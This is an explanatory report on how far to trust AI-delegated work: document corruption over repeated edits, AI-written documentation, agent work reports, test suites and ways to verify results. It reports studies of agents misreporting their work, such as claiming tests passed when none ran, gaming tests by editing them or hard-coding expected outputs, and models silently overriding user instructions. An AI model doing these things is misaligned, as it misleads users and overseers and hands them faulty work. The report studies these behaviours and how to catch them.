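Laban and colleagues separated deletion from alteration by counting elements, such as ledger entries, before and after each round trip. If a file starts with 100 entries, comes back with 90 and scores 70%, they attribute 10 points of the loss to deletion and 20 to alteration. By this measure, deletion caused 70–73% of the loss for the weak models GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22–27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

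The count misses a deletion if the model also invents or duplicates an entry, so the method probably classes some deletions as alterations. When the team labelled individual failures by type, deletion's share varied much less, from 28% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 43% for GPT-4o and one other model. The difference is in the same direction as in the first figures, but the contrast between weak and strong models may be smaller than those figures suggest.

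A shrunken file suggests that content is missing, but a ledger with altered amounts can still have the right number of entries in the right order, so counting them won't reveal the errors.

### Tools, newer models and Microsoft's clarification

In the main experiment, the models had to write out every file in full. In a further test, four GPT models also had tools to read, write and delete files and to run Python code. Their final scores were 6 points lower on average than without the tools, and GPT-5.4's was 3 points lower. But the models had no dedicated tool for replacing a single passage, as many coding agents do. They could have written Python code for that purpose, yet GPT-5.4 still wrote files out by hand in about half of its tasks. The result is therefore weak evidence about agents with good editing tools.

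Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with a simplified harness (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). It adds that production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialised tools. That is plausible, but the notes give no measurements of how much these help.

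The newest models in the study date from March 2026, and later ones would probably lose less. GPT-5.4 had a final score of 71.5%, compared with 14.7% for GPT-4o, whose tested version was 16 months older. Studies from later in 2026 suggest that unwanted changes remain a problem, but they used different tests, so they can't be used to update these scores. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark in which agents edit documents in their original file formats, found that agents performed substantially worse when tasks were longer or required them to preserve a document's structure.

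Newer models also make some unrequested changes deliberately. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 workplace requests, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or altered the instructions without flagging the change in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, while the other 13 models averaged 5.8%. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude models' changes, the models acknowledged substituting their own judgement in about three-quarters of cases. The rates aren't comparable with DELEGATE-52's because the models were writing new drafts rather than editing the same files repeatedly, but they do suggest that more accurate copying won't remove every silent change.

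### Safer ways to edit

The main argument for targeted edits is that a model can't garble text it doesn't have to reproduce. *PatchWrite* (2026) applies this to AI-drafted research papers. Its system confines each change to specified lines and keeps the new version only if the document still compiles and passes a check of its evidence. In a test with 24 short manuscripts and eight seeded errors, the system scored 1.00 for preservation, against 0.00 for the alternative. This result follows largely from the design, because the system can't change any other lines. The test didn't measure how good a model's own edits would be.

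*Reviser* (2026) compared editing with rewriting in very small models trained on the same data. On one general test, the editing model matched the reference answer exactly about twice as often as the rewriting model. The rewriting model tended to change text it should have kept, but it was better at correcting grammar. *Detect, Remask, Repair* (2026) found that local repairs worked well for outdated figures in summaries of developing events, but that a fresh summary was better when later evidence changed the whole story.

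Splitting a ledger is hard to do with small edits because every entry moves. The model could instead choose a category for each entry and have an ordinary script copy the entries unchanged.

Version control keeps a record of every saved version of a file, which makes a bad edit easier to find and lets a user undo it even after later edits have hidden it. If the original was sound and the twentieth version is damaged, the user can check a version in the middle, rule out the half that can't contain the first bad edit, and repeat. This takes about five checks, provided that the damage stayed in the file once it appeared.

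Comparing each new version with the last catches the damage sooner. If the analyst in the falls example asks for a correction to one hospital's figures, the other 119 rows should stay identical, and a program can check that quickly. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (2026) measures the share of the original that a new version keeps word for word. The right share depends on the edit, since a good revision may replace much of a document, but a one-row correction that keeps only 60% of the table has clearly gone wrong.

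After a split or a merge, a line-by-line comparison marks almost everything as changed. The user can instead check that the same transactions are present with the same dates and amounts. Asking a model whether two versions match is a weak substitute. When Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate pairs of similar length, its ratings correlated at only 0.47 with their programs' scores, and AI reviewers tended to rate damaged files too highly.

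When each version is compared only with the last one, any damage missed in one check becomes part of the standard for the next. *ConserveEdit* (2026) found a related problem in image editing, where changes based on the latest version could accumulate drift but changes tied to the original image didn't. It therefore helps to keep the original file and sometimes check the newest version against it, at least for the parts that no request should have changed.

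## What can go wrong when nobody checks AI-written documentation?

DELEGATE-52 could measure damage because each edited file had an original to compare it with. Newly written documents have no original, and AI work produces many of them, such as code comments, user guides, data dictionaries, descriptions of proposed code changes, and the agent's own report of what it did. Because prose doesn't run, no test fails when a sentence is false, and the error stays until a person notices it.

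### A blank with the wrong meaning

Suppose the falls agent shares its table before the cleaning step, so the table still has rows with blanks. For twelve hospitals, the script could read the bed-days but not the scanned page with the number of falls, so it left that number blank to mean "not found". The agent then had to explain the blanks in the data dictionary, and wrote "Number of falls in the year. Blank if none occurred." This explanation is plausible but false, and it doesn't change how the code runs.

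A second analyst follows the dictionary, replaces the blanks with zeros, and gets 4,080 falls over 1,200,000 bed-days, or 3.4 per 1,000, when the true rate is 4.2. Dropping the twelve rows gave 3.8, so trusting the documentation gives a worse answer than discarding the blanks without asking what they mean. The twelve hospitals would also rank as the safest in the region, with no falls, although their real rate is about twice that of the others.

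Every later analysis that follows the dictionary will undercount in the same way. A manager might visit the twelve hospitals to learn how they prevent falls. Another agent might receive the table and the dictionary, make the same substitution and describe it in a new methods note. The two documents would then agree only because one was copied from the other. Few people will open the script and the original hospital reports, which contain the evidence against the sentence.

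### How accurate is AI-written documentation?

Bae, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Your Trace*, generated documentation for 20 Python projects with several systems and had the model Claude Haiku 4.5 check the claims against the code. The code supported 84.5% of the claims in project overviews written by the coding agent Claude Code, and 81.5% of those by DeepWiki, a commercial documentation service. The team's own system, which compares each new page with related earlier ones, reached 97–98%. With existing systems, 13% of the pairs of documents describing connected parts of a project also contradicted each other.

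If errors are independent and claims are 84.5% accurate, a page with ten claims has an 81% chance of at least one being unsupported. At 98.3%, the team's best result, the chance is still 16%. All these figures depend on one AI reviewer's judgement.

Documentation can also be accurate but leave out what its reader needs. *DoGBench* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on real software projects, where they had to respond to a code change or a reported gap in the user documentation. The best agent scored 47.3 out of 100 on a measure that combined the quality of its updates with its ability to leave the documentation alone when no change was needed.

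The team's audit of 1,267 updates found invented content, such as non-existent commands, in only 6.1%. Other faults were more common, and an update could have several. The audit found that 36.6% misdescribed something real, 45.5% left out a step or decision the reader's task required, and 21.0% left out a prerequisite. Two authors work for a company that sells documentation agents. AI models did much of the grading, though the scoring model agreed with human judgements on 93.9% of 330 criteria.

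The misdescriptions often applied a fact too broadly. One agent wrote that version 4 of Helm, a tool for installing software on server clusters, uses a certain update method by default. That is true of new installations, but those created with version 3 keep the old method unless the user switches. The agent explained this further down, after its opening sentence had given some readers the wrong default.

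In 33.1% of the updates, the agent missed the decisive evidence and filled the gap with a plausible assumption, as the falls agent did with its blanks. Gaps in existing documentation also led to new gaps, because some agents searched for a feature, found no mention of it, and concluded that the project had left it out on purpose.

### Descriptions that don't match the change

A reviewer usually reads the description of a pull request before the code. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) scored the descriptions of 23,247 pull requests by five agents. The score depended on whether the description's length suited the amount of changed code, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording suited the type of task. By this measure, 1.7% of the pull requests had a serious mismatch. The rate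 ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

The true rate is probably higher. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of 600 by hand. The formula found only 55% of the serious mismatches in that sample, and 74% of those it flagged were real. Correcting for both gives roughly 2.4%, although the sample was not a simple random one. More fundamentally, the formula doesn't test whether individual sentences are true. A description of suitable length that named the right files but gave the wrong meaning for a blank would score well.

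The researchers also classified 432 partial or complete mismatches by hand. In 45.4%, the description listed changes that the agent had not made, and in 22.0% it understated the scope of the change. Understatement is harder to catch, because a reviewer who looks in the code for each change in the description will find them all.

Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with serious mismatches and 80.0% of the rest. This gap may not mean that reviewers notice false descriptions, because Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched requests, and maintainers accepted only 3.4% of those. Many of Copilot's requests may have been unfinished, since the team advises reviewers to check that the change isn't empty and to look for phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". Maintainers accepted 62.5% of the mismatched requests by OpenAI's Codex.

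### Reports of checks that never ran

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with automatic logs of their actions in 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' real work with coding agents. In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass" but had not run any tests. Its log showed twelve actions, and the only commands were text searches through the test files. Other agents reported uploading changes or opening a numbered pull request when their logs contained no such action.

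Even an accurate report covers little of the work. The typical session had 59 actions, while the typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions. The further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the log.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports by hand and found that 37.2% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support. These claims went well beyond invented checks, and included overstated results and wrong technical explanations. Often the agent had done a real check that didn't establish what it reported. One agent ran a tool that looks for faults in code, but kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". It reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting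 error. Another passed 225 tests and reported "Done" after sending the finished work to the wrong repository.

Complaints from users show the same problem. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 16,118 episodes in 20,574 sessions in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. In 22.6% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work. Objections became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but the share that involved misreporting grew. The method can't count false reports that nobody challenged. All three studies use SWE-chat, where most sessions involve Claude Code, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across three separate datasets would be.

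Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build or improve other agents, nine final reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with the records. In four of the nine, the agent reported that code worked or had passed a check, although the final version had never run. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, vouched for a file that differed from every version it had tried.

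A false report can be an honest mistake. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception, counts a coding report as deceptive only if the log shows that the agent knew of a failure, unfinished work or a skipped check and reported the opposite. If an agent accurately reports that its tests passed and hidden tests fail later, it has made an ordinary mistake. The distinction matters to the people who train the model, but a user who relies on the report gets faulty code either way.

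### When models and programmers rely on the text

A false comment doesn't change how a program runs, but it can mislead whoever works on the program next. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 17 models could predict the output of short programs, then added comments that contradicted the code. Accuracy fell by an average of 13.5 percentage points. Those models are now old. Three early reasoning models resisted most of the study's distractions better, but they produced two to three times as much reasoning text.

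Comments also influence the code a model writes after them. In *Talking to Itself While Coding*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave weaker models comments written by stronger ones. Comments from correct solutions raised the first-attempt success rate by 17.2%, while comments written for a different problem lowered it by 20.8%.

Programmers can be misled too. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025) cites research by Börstler and Paech suggesting that comments make code seem more readable, whatever their quality. Yang and colleagues describe another study, in which a participant relied on a comment describing behaviour the code didn't have.

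More than 60,000 public repositories contain an instruction file meant mainly for agents, often named AGENTS.md, with a description of the project and instructions for working on it. Agents can write these files themselves, and the companies that make the agents recommend it. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the files help. Four combinations of agent and model attempted 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 from less familiar ones, with and without an instruction file.

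In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), model-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, both within the range of chance, and raised costs by 20% and 23%. Files written by the projects' own developers raised success by 2.4%, also within the range of chance, but did significantly better than the model-written ones. The overviews of the code didn't help agents find the relevant files sooner. The models date from 2025 and were already proficient in Python, so the results might differ for a less common language. The paper also mentions a study of Codex agents that found efficiency gains, but criticises it for not controlling how the agents received the file.

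Agents did follow the instructions. They used a particular package manager 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. An outdated line can therefore do harm. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) found that agents used an outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs and followed an outdated procedure in 55 of 80, but never went to an outdated code location in 84 runs. No agent made these mistakes when the line was corrected. The agents relied on an outdated line when the task required that information and offered no other starting point. An agent that has to interpret blanks in a table using only the data dictionary is in the same position.

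The agents cited the instruction file before acting on the outdated line in only 2 of the 133 affected runs, so a user who followed the agents' messages would rarely have learned where the mistake came from.

### Making documentation checkable

Python's doctest tool runs the examples in a document and compares the results with those on the page, so an example that no longer works fails the test. It doesn't check the sentences around the example. An example where the script reads a scanned page and returns a blank would pass, even next to the false explanation of what a blank means. An example with a hospital that really had no falls would be more useful, because the script would return 0 and a reader might wonder why the result wasn't blank.

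A program can also generate reference pages from the code, listing every function's name, inputs and default values. These details stay correct if somebody regenerates the pages after each change. But a generated page for the falls table would list a column of whole numbers that may be blank, without explaining what a blank means. *DocAgent* (2025) applies a related check to AI-written text. It measures how many of the functions and other components mentioned in the text exist in the code. This catches mentions of invented components, which were among the rarer faults in the DoGBench audit, but it would miss the false sentence about the falls column, because that column exists.

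Another approach is to have a model describe in plain language what the finished code does, so that the user can compare the description with what they wanted. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) found that such descriptions could expose 156 of 191 bugs in code from one model and 169 of 203 in code from another. A reader could recognise these bugs from the text, but busy readers might still miss them. Typical examples were code that filtered out records the user wanted to keep, and code that returned a substitute value instead of reporting an error. The falls script did both. A line in its description such as "if there is no number, write a blank" would have contradicted the data dictionary. But the description wouldn't have shown that twelve hospitals had sent scans, because that fact is in the hospital reports and not in the code.

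Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose that reports of completed work link each claimed result to the logged action that verified it, and mark claims that have no such action. "All tests pass" would be marked if the log contained no test run. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares a report's claims with the log. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. GPT-6 Astra found 60% when simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

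A link to evidence helps only if the evidence supports the claim. One agent reported that a new version was "deployed and healthy" based on a real health check of the previous version. Readers also can't use links to find a missing warning, because there is no claim to trace.

The most demanding test of documentation is whether someone can reproduce the work from it. Bae and colleagues tried this with two models. They removed the contents of 564 functions and had the models rewrite them from the documentation and each function's first line, which names its inputs. With documentation from the team's own system, about 46% of the rewritten functions passed their tests at the first attempt. Some of the failures may be due to the small size of the models.

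For the falls table, the reader would need to start from the 120 scanned hospital reports, because working from only the table and the dictionary will give the same 3.4. The reports show falls where the table has blanks, so the reader's count will differ and reveal that the sentence is false. Reproduction can also reveal an unstated assumption, because the reader has to decide what to do wherever the document gives no instruction, and may decide differently from the author. A second copy of the same model may well make the same choice, so a person or a different model is a better reader.

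Documentation can omit a warning even if a reader can reproduce every number in it. For example, if some hospitals count only falls that cause an injury, nobody should use a table of falls by hospital to rank them. A reader could recalculate every number in the table correctly without learning this.

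## What does a passing test suite show about code nobody has read?

Code has an advantage over documentation because a computer can run it and compare the result with a known answer. A test does this for a single case, giving the program an input and failing if the output differs from what the tester expected. A test suite is a collection of tests and is often the main check on code that nobody reads.

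A test suite covers only a sample of the situations a program has to handle. Suppose the analyst in the falls example tests the script on three of the 120 hospital reports, picked at random, and compares its figures with the printed ones. Twelve of the reports are scans that the script can't read, but there is a 73% chance that none of the three is a scan, in which case the script would pass every test and leave out twelve hospitals' figures.

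### How much a pass is worth

A pass is stronger evidence that code is right when wrong code rarely passes. Suppose half of an agent's attempts at a task are right, right code always passes, and wrong code passes one time in five. Out of 100 attempts, 50 right ones and 10 wrong ones pass, so 1 in 6 passing attempts is wrong. A pass from the same suite is much weaker evidence on a harder task. If only 10 of 100 attempts are right, 18 wrong ones also pass, and nearly two-thirds of the passing attempts are wrong.

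Agents usually run the tests themselves and try again after a failure. If each wrong attempt has a 20% chance of passing, at least one of ten independent wrong attempts will pass 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). But as in the earlier ten-step pipeline, retries don't change the share of accepted programs that are wrong if every new attempt has the same chance of being right.

But suppose the agent always succeeds at half of its tasks and always fails at the other half, perhaps because it misreads what they ask for. With one attempt per task, 1 in 6 passing programs is wrong, as before. With up to ten attempts, the agent eventually gets a wrong program past the tests on about 45 of every 50 tasks it fails, and 47% of the passing programs are wrong. A pass on the first attempt is therefore better evidence than a pass on the tenth, but a user who sees only "all tests pass" doesn't know which attempt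 passed. Real retries can be worse, because the agent reads the error message and changes the code to suit the test.

### How often wrong code passes

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 4,487 AI-written solutions that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. For each solution, an AI agent looked for task requirements that the code might violate and wrote new tests for them. It kept a test only if the benchmark's own reference solution passed it. A second agent removed any test that checked for something the task didn't require. Of the 4,487 solutions, 1,545 (34.4%) failed at least one of the remaining tests.

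Some of these faults were small. One solution failed only when a program copied a list, in reverse, into itself. Others made the result useless. In a data compression task, the original test checked only that the new output was smaller than a previous one. The agent's code made the output smaller by cutting off the end, so the output was no longer a valid compressed file.

The published counts also let us estimate how often wrong code passes. The last column of the table gives this estimate, assuming that every solution that failed the original tests was wrong.

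| Benchmark | Attempts | Passed | Passed but wrong | Share of passes that were wrong | Share of wrong attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,000 | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 24% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,462 | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 6,236 | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 27% |

On all three benchmarks, about a quarter of the wrong attempts passed. Passes on DeepSWE were far less trustworthy mainly because its tasks were harder, so agents made more wrong attempts. To judge a pass, a user needs to know roughly how often the agent succeeds at that kind of work, as well as how good the tests are.

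These figures depend on how strictly GPT-5.5, the model used by both auditing agents, interprets a task. A simpler version of the audit reused each new test on every solution to the same task, without judging each failure separately. It rejected 64% of the passing solutions on three benchmarks, but the full audit rejected only about half of those.

### What maintainers reject

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked in March 2026 how much AI code that passes its tests would satisfy the maintainers responsible for a project. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects in which an agent must fix a reported problem without seeing the tests. Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of those projects, reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed. The changes covered 95 tasks and came from five models, the newest being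 GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The maintainers weren't told who or what had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a 34% acceptance rate became an adjusted score of 50%. On average, adjusted acceptance was about 24 percentage points below the automated test score, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

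Not all of these rejections mean that the code gave wrong results. The maintainers' recorded reasons included failing to solve the problem, breaking other code, and poor quality, such as being long-winded or ignoring the project's conventions. The main improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus was that many changes went from failing the tests to failing only on quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Anthropic models.

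Objections to code quality matter much less to an analyst who runs a script once than to people who will maintain the code for years, so the 24-point gap overstates the analyst's risk. Yao and colleagues ignored style in their audit and found that only 7.6% of the passing solutions on the same benchmark broke a requirement. They also used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

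In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), Simon Ritter, deputy chief technical officer of the Java company Azul, suggests that the rejections may mean the projects have too few tests, and that judgments about style are partly opinion. But opinion can't explain the whole gap, because the results were very similar when METR counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to acceptable.

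The study has several other limits. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor can normally revise their work after feedback, so METR doesn't claim that agents can't meet the maintainers' standards. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, and may have recognised some of the old human changes. The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, which had a single reviewer, so one person's strictness may have greatly affected that result. The models are also more than a year old.

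A benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tests something similar on newer models, although it isn't a replication. For *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) worked with maintainers of 36 projects, who wrote 150 tasks and listed the faults that would make them refuse a change. A solution with any such fault scores zero, and the others get partial credit for quality. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, Cognition has since moved its leaderboard to a second version, so these scores are out of date too.

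One of the FrontierCode tasks shows why better tests wouldn't remove every objection. The agent had to send all of a program's warnings through one new function. For a warning with several lines, Opus 4.8's code sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. All the lines currently end up in the same place, so no test of the output can detect the difference. If somebody later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new place.

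### Tests that reject good code

Test suites can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One suite loaded a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the task, so a working fix with a different function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't part of the task. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a human-written change that fixed three.

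OpenAI audited tasks that were difficult for its model, and those are more likely to have faulty tests. The tasks it found to be flawed make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, but the audit doesn't show how many of the other 362 are flawed. METR found that the tests had rejected a valid solution in only one of 27 tasks, though that sample was small and not random.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes. Passing those tests was therefore stronger evidence of memorization than of programming skill.

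OpenAI initially recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents and researchers found 200 broken tasks out of 731, and a separate review by engineers found 249. Some tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions, and the engineers judged that 9.4% of all the tasks had tests weak enough to let incomplete solutions pass.

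Correct code can fail a faulty test, so a failed test doesn't prove that the code is wrong. An agent that finds such a conflict should report it. If it aims only to pass the tests, it will change the correct code into wrong code.

### Code written to satisfy the tests

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents take shortcuts to pass tests. They altered existing coding tasks so that at least one test contradicted the instructions, for example by expecting 3 where the right answer was 2. They told the agents to follow the instructions and not to edit the tests, so any pass meant that the agent had taken a shortcut.

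When one expected value in the tests was wrong, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks from large software projects but only 2.9% of those based on short programming puzzles. Some agents edited the tests anyway. Others wrote code that checked for the test's input and returned the expected answer, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded. A few programs counted how many times the test had called them and returned different outputs for the same input.

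The wording of the prompt made a large difference on the puzzles. When two tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 took shortcuts 92% of the time under a loose prompt, but only 1% of the time with instructions to stop and explain if a test was flawed. On the large projects, a similar change lowered the rate only from 66% to 54%. Giving the agent a way to stop and ask for human help worked better there, cutting GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but it did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Allowing several submissions raised the average success rate on the normal tasks from 80% to 83% and the shortcut rate on impossible ones from 33% to 38%.

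Models from 2026 still take these shortcuts. Claude Mythos Preview cheated 37.5% of the time on impossible coding problems, or 20% with a prompt that discouraged cheating, according to *Section 4a*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on the model. For Claude Opus 4.7, All Things How reports 45% without such a prompt and 12.5% with one. These rates aren't comparable with those from ImpossibleBench because Anthropic used different problems. Anthropic has also released newer models since. The rates don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where most tests agree with the instructions.

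Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that newer models generally exploited one benchmark's standard test setup more than older ones did, although GPT models were an exception. Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate fell from 91% to 82% under a stricter setup. Part of the problem was that agents could find known fixes, which is less of a concern for a new script with no published solution.

Agents can also pass correct tests without building a working program. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel, with visible tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests then used the same features together. For a database, one visible test might combine two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test would do both in one query.

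The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but with Claude Code, the pass rate on the hidden tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. The gap tended to grow with the size of the program. It was at most 21 points when the reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, but reached 100 points above 25,000 lines, where at least one agent passed every visible test and no hidden ones. More rounds of work didn't reliably close the gap. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the test inputs in a lookup table.

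Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap between visible and hidden test results as gaming, but *Countdown-Code* (2026) cautions that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't by itself evidence of gaming. An agent can also fail hidden tests because it made an honest mistake and built features that don't work together. A prompt against cheating can't fix that mistake, but visible tests that combine features might help with both gaming and design mistakes.

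### When the same agent writes the tests

The tests that agents write for their own code may check very little. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes agents made that were meant to speed up software. More than a third of the changes altered tests, but only one in nine included a test of performance. In most of the merged fixes, the tests also passed on the old, slow code. Such tests may still catch damage to other behavior, but they can't show that the fix worked.

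A developer can easily find out whether an agent's new tests check its change, without reading the code, by undoing the change and running those tests. At least one should fail. FrontierCode applies this check to the tests that agents submit.

A test can fail on the old code and still be wrong. If the falls agent misreads "bed-days" the same way in both the script and its test, the test will pass, and it will fail if someone later corrects the script.

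Such shared misreadings can make a pass much weaker evidence that the code is correct. In the earlier example, half of the attempts were wrong, and one in five of those passed. Suppose that 40% of the wrong attempts come from misreading the task, and that the agent's tests contain the same misreading and so pass all of them. If the other wrong attempts still pass one time in five, then out of 100 attempts, 26 wrong ones pass alongside the 50 right ones. About 1 in 3 passing attempts is then wrong, up from 1 in 6.

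### Tests written first or held back

If the tests exist before the code, the agent can't run its program and record the output as the expected answer. But if the same agent writes both, the tests can repeat any misreading in the code, so somebody else has to supply at least some of the expected values. The analyst could open five hospital reports, including any that look unusual, and write down the falls and the occupied bed-days by hand. A script that uses available bed-days would then fail on the first of those reports where available and occupied bed-days differ.

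Hiding tests from an agent prevents it from writing code to fit them. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful shortcuts fell almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on the normal tasks because they had less to guide them. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored their performance, though they could still recognise test inputs.

A user can get some of both benefits by showing the agent most of the tests and hiding a few until the end. The hidden tests lose their value if the agent learns the results and tries again, because it then gets several chances to pass by luck. If the code fails them, the user needs new hidden tests for the next version.

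### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how good a test suite is. A tool makes many copies of the program, plants one small bug in each, and counts how many of the bugs the tests catch. Suppose a program should flag a hospital for review if it has 5 or more falls per 1,000 bed-days. Its suite has two tests, which check that a rate of 7 produces a flag and a rate of 3 does not.

| Planted bug | Result for 7 | Result for 3 | Caught? |
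|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if above 5 | Flag | No flag | No |
| Flag if 6 or more | Flag | No flag | No |
| Flag if 5 or less | No flag | Flag | Yes |
| Always flag | Flag | Flag | Yes |

The suite catches two of the four planted bugs, a score of 50%. Adding a third test, which expects a flag at a rate of exactly 5, catches the other two. The tool can find this gap without information about hospitals, and the user can see the score without reading the program. A perfect score isn't always possible, because some planted changes don't affect what the program does.

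A high score means the tests closely check what the code does, but the code may still not do what the user wanted. The tool can only plant bugs in code that exists. The falls script has no code for reading scanned pages, so a suite could catch every planted bug without testing a single scan.

Yao and colleagues compared their audit with SWE-ABS, a method that strengthens a test suite partly by adding tests that catch bugs planted in the reference solution. On three benchmarks, the strengthened suites caught only 9.9% of the faulty solutions that the audit had found. They attribute this to SWE-ABS generating its tests before it has access to any agent's solution, so the tests can only target predicted mistakes. The comparison favours their method because it uses the audit as the standard. Still, the result suggests that it helps to add some tests after the code is written, aimed at its likely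 weak points.

### Property tests

A property test checks a rule that should hold for every input, whereas an ordinary test needs the right answer for a particular input. A tool generates hundreds of random inputs and looks for one that breaks the rule. Property tests are useful when nobody knows the right answer, as with the regional falls rate. The analyst could require that every hospital in the input has a row in the output, that the order of the reports doesn't affect the rate, and that the regional rate lies between the lowest and highest hospital rates.

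The first rule would expose the faulty cleaning step as soon as the tool generated a report with a missing number, because the script would remove that hospital. But a script that used available bed-days could satisfy all three rules, so the analyst would still need a few answers worked out by hand.

The number of random inputs matters less than what they contain. If a bug affects 1 in 100 of the generated inputs, a test with 300 of them will miss it 5% of the time, but if it affects 1 in 10,000, the test will miss it 97% of the time. If the tool generates only readable reports, adding more of them won't show how the code handles a scan. A trusted older program can supply a known answer for each random input, and a formal proof can cover inputs that no tool generates, but both still depend on somebody having described the task correctly.

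## When does a checked final result justify trusting the steps behind it?

A test suite runs a program on a sample of inputs, but a person often needs only one output and can sometimes check it directly. Anyone can confirm that a completed sudoku is right, whether the solver reasoned or guessed, by comparing it with the printed clues and checking that no digit repeats in any row, column or box.

A check is sound if it never accepts a wrong result. If a sound check covers everything one needs from a result, it doesn't matter how the result was produced. Computer scientists worked out this argument and its limits long before AI models wrote code, and it also applies to AI work.

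### Checking answers instead of programs

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan defined the idea precisely in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, first published in 1989. Their checker examines a program's output for one input. If the program is correct on every input, the checker must almost always accept. If the output for this input is wrong, the checker must almost always report a fault. When the program is right on this input but wrong on others, the definition allows either response, so acceptance is evidence only about that output. Blum and Kannan also required the checker to be much faster than the program, so that it couldn't redo the calculation and repeat the same mistake.

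Some outputs are hard to check without help. Suppose a program reports that 6 is the largest whole number that divides both 18 and 30. A user can easily confirm that 6 divides both, but ruling out a larger number takes more work. The program can help by adding a certificate, extra output that lets a simple checker confirm the result without trusting the program. Here the certificate could be 2 × 18 − 1 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides both 18 and 30 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 6 and can't be larger than 6. In *Certifying Algorithms* (2011), McConnell, Mehlhorn, Näher and Schweitzer collected many algorithms that supply certificates and argued that only such algorithms are satisfactory for complex tasks.

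*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) uses the example of a file sent from one computer's disk to another's across a network. A network at MIT checked the data on every link, but a faulty machine between two links swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. The swaps corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the link checks missed the damage because it happened between links. Comparing the file on the destination disk with the original covers every step at once, including steps that nobody thought to check.

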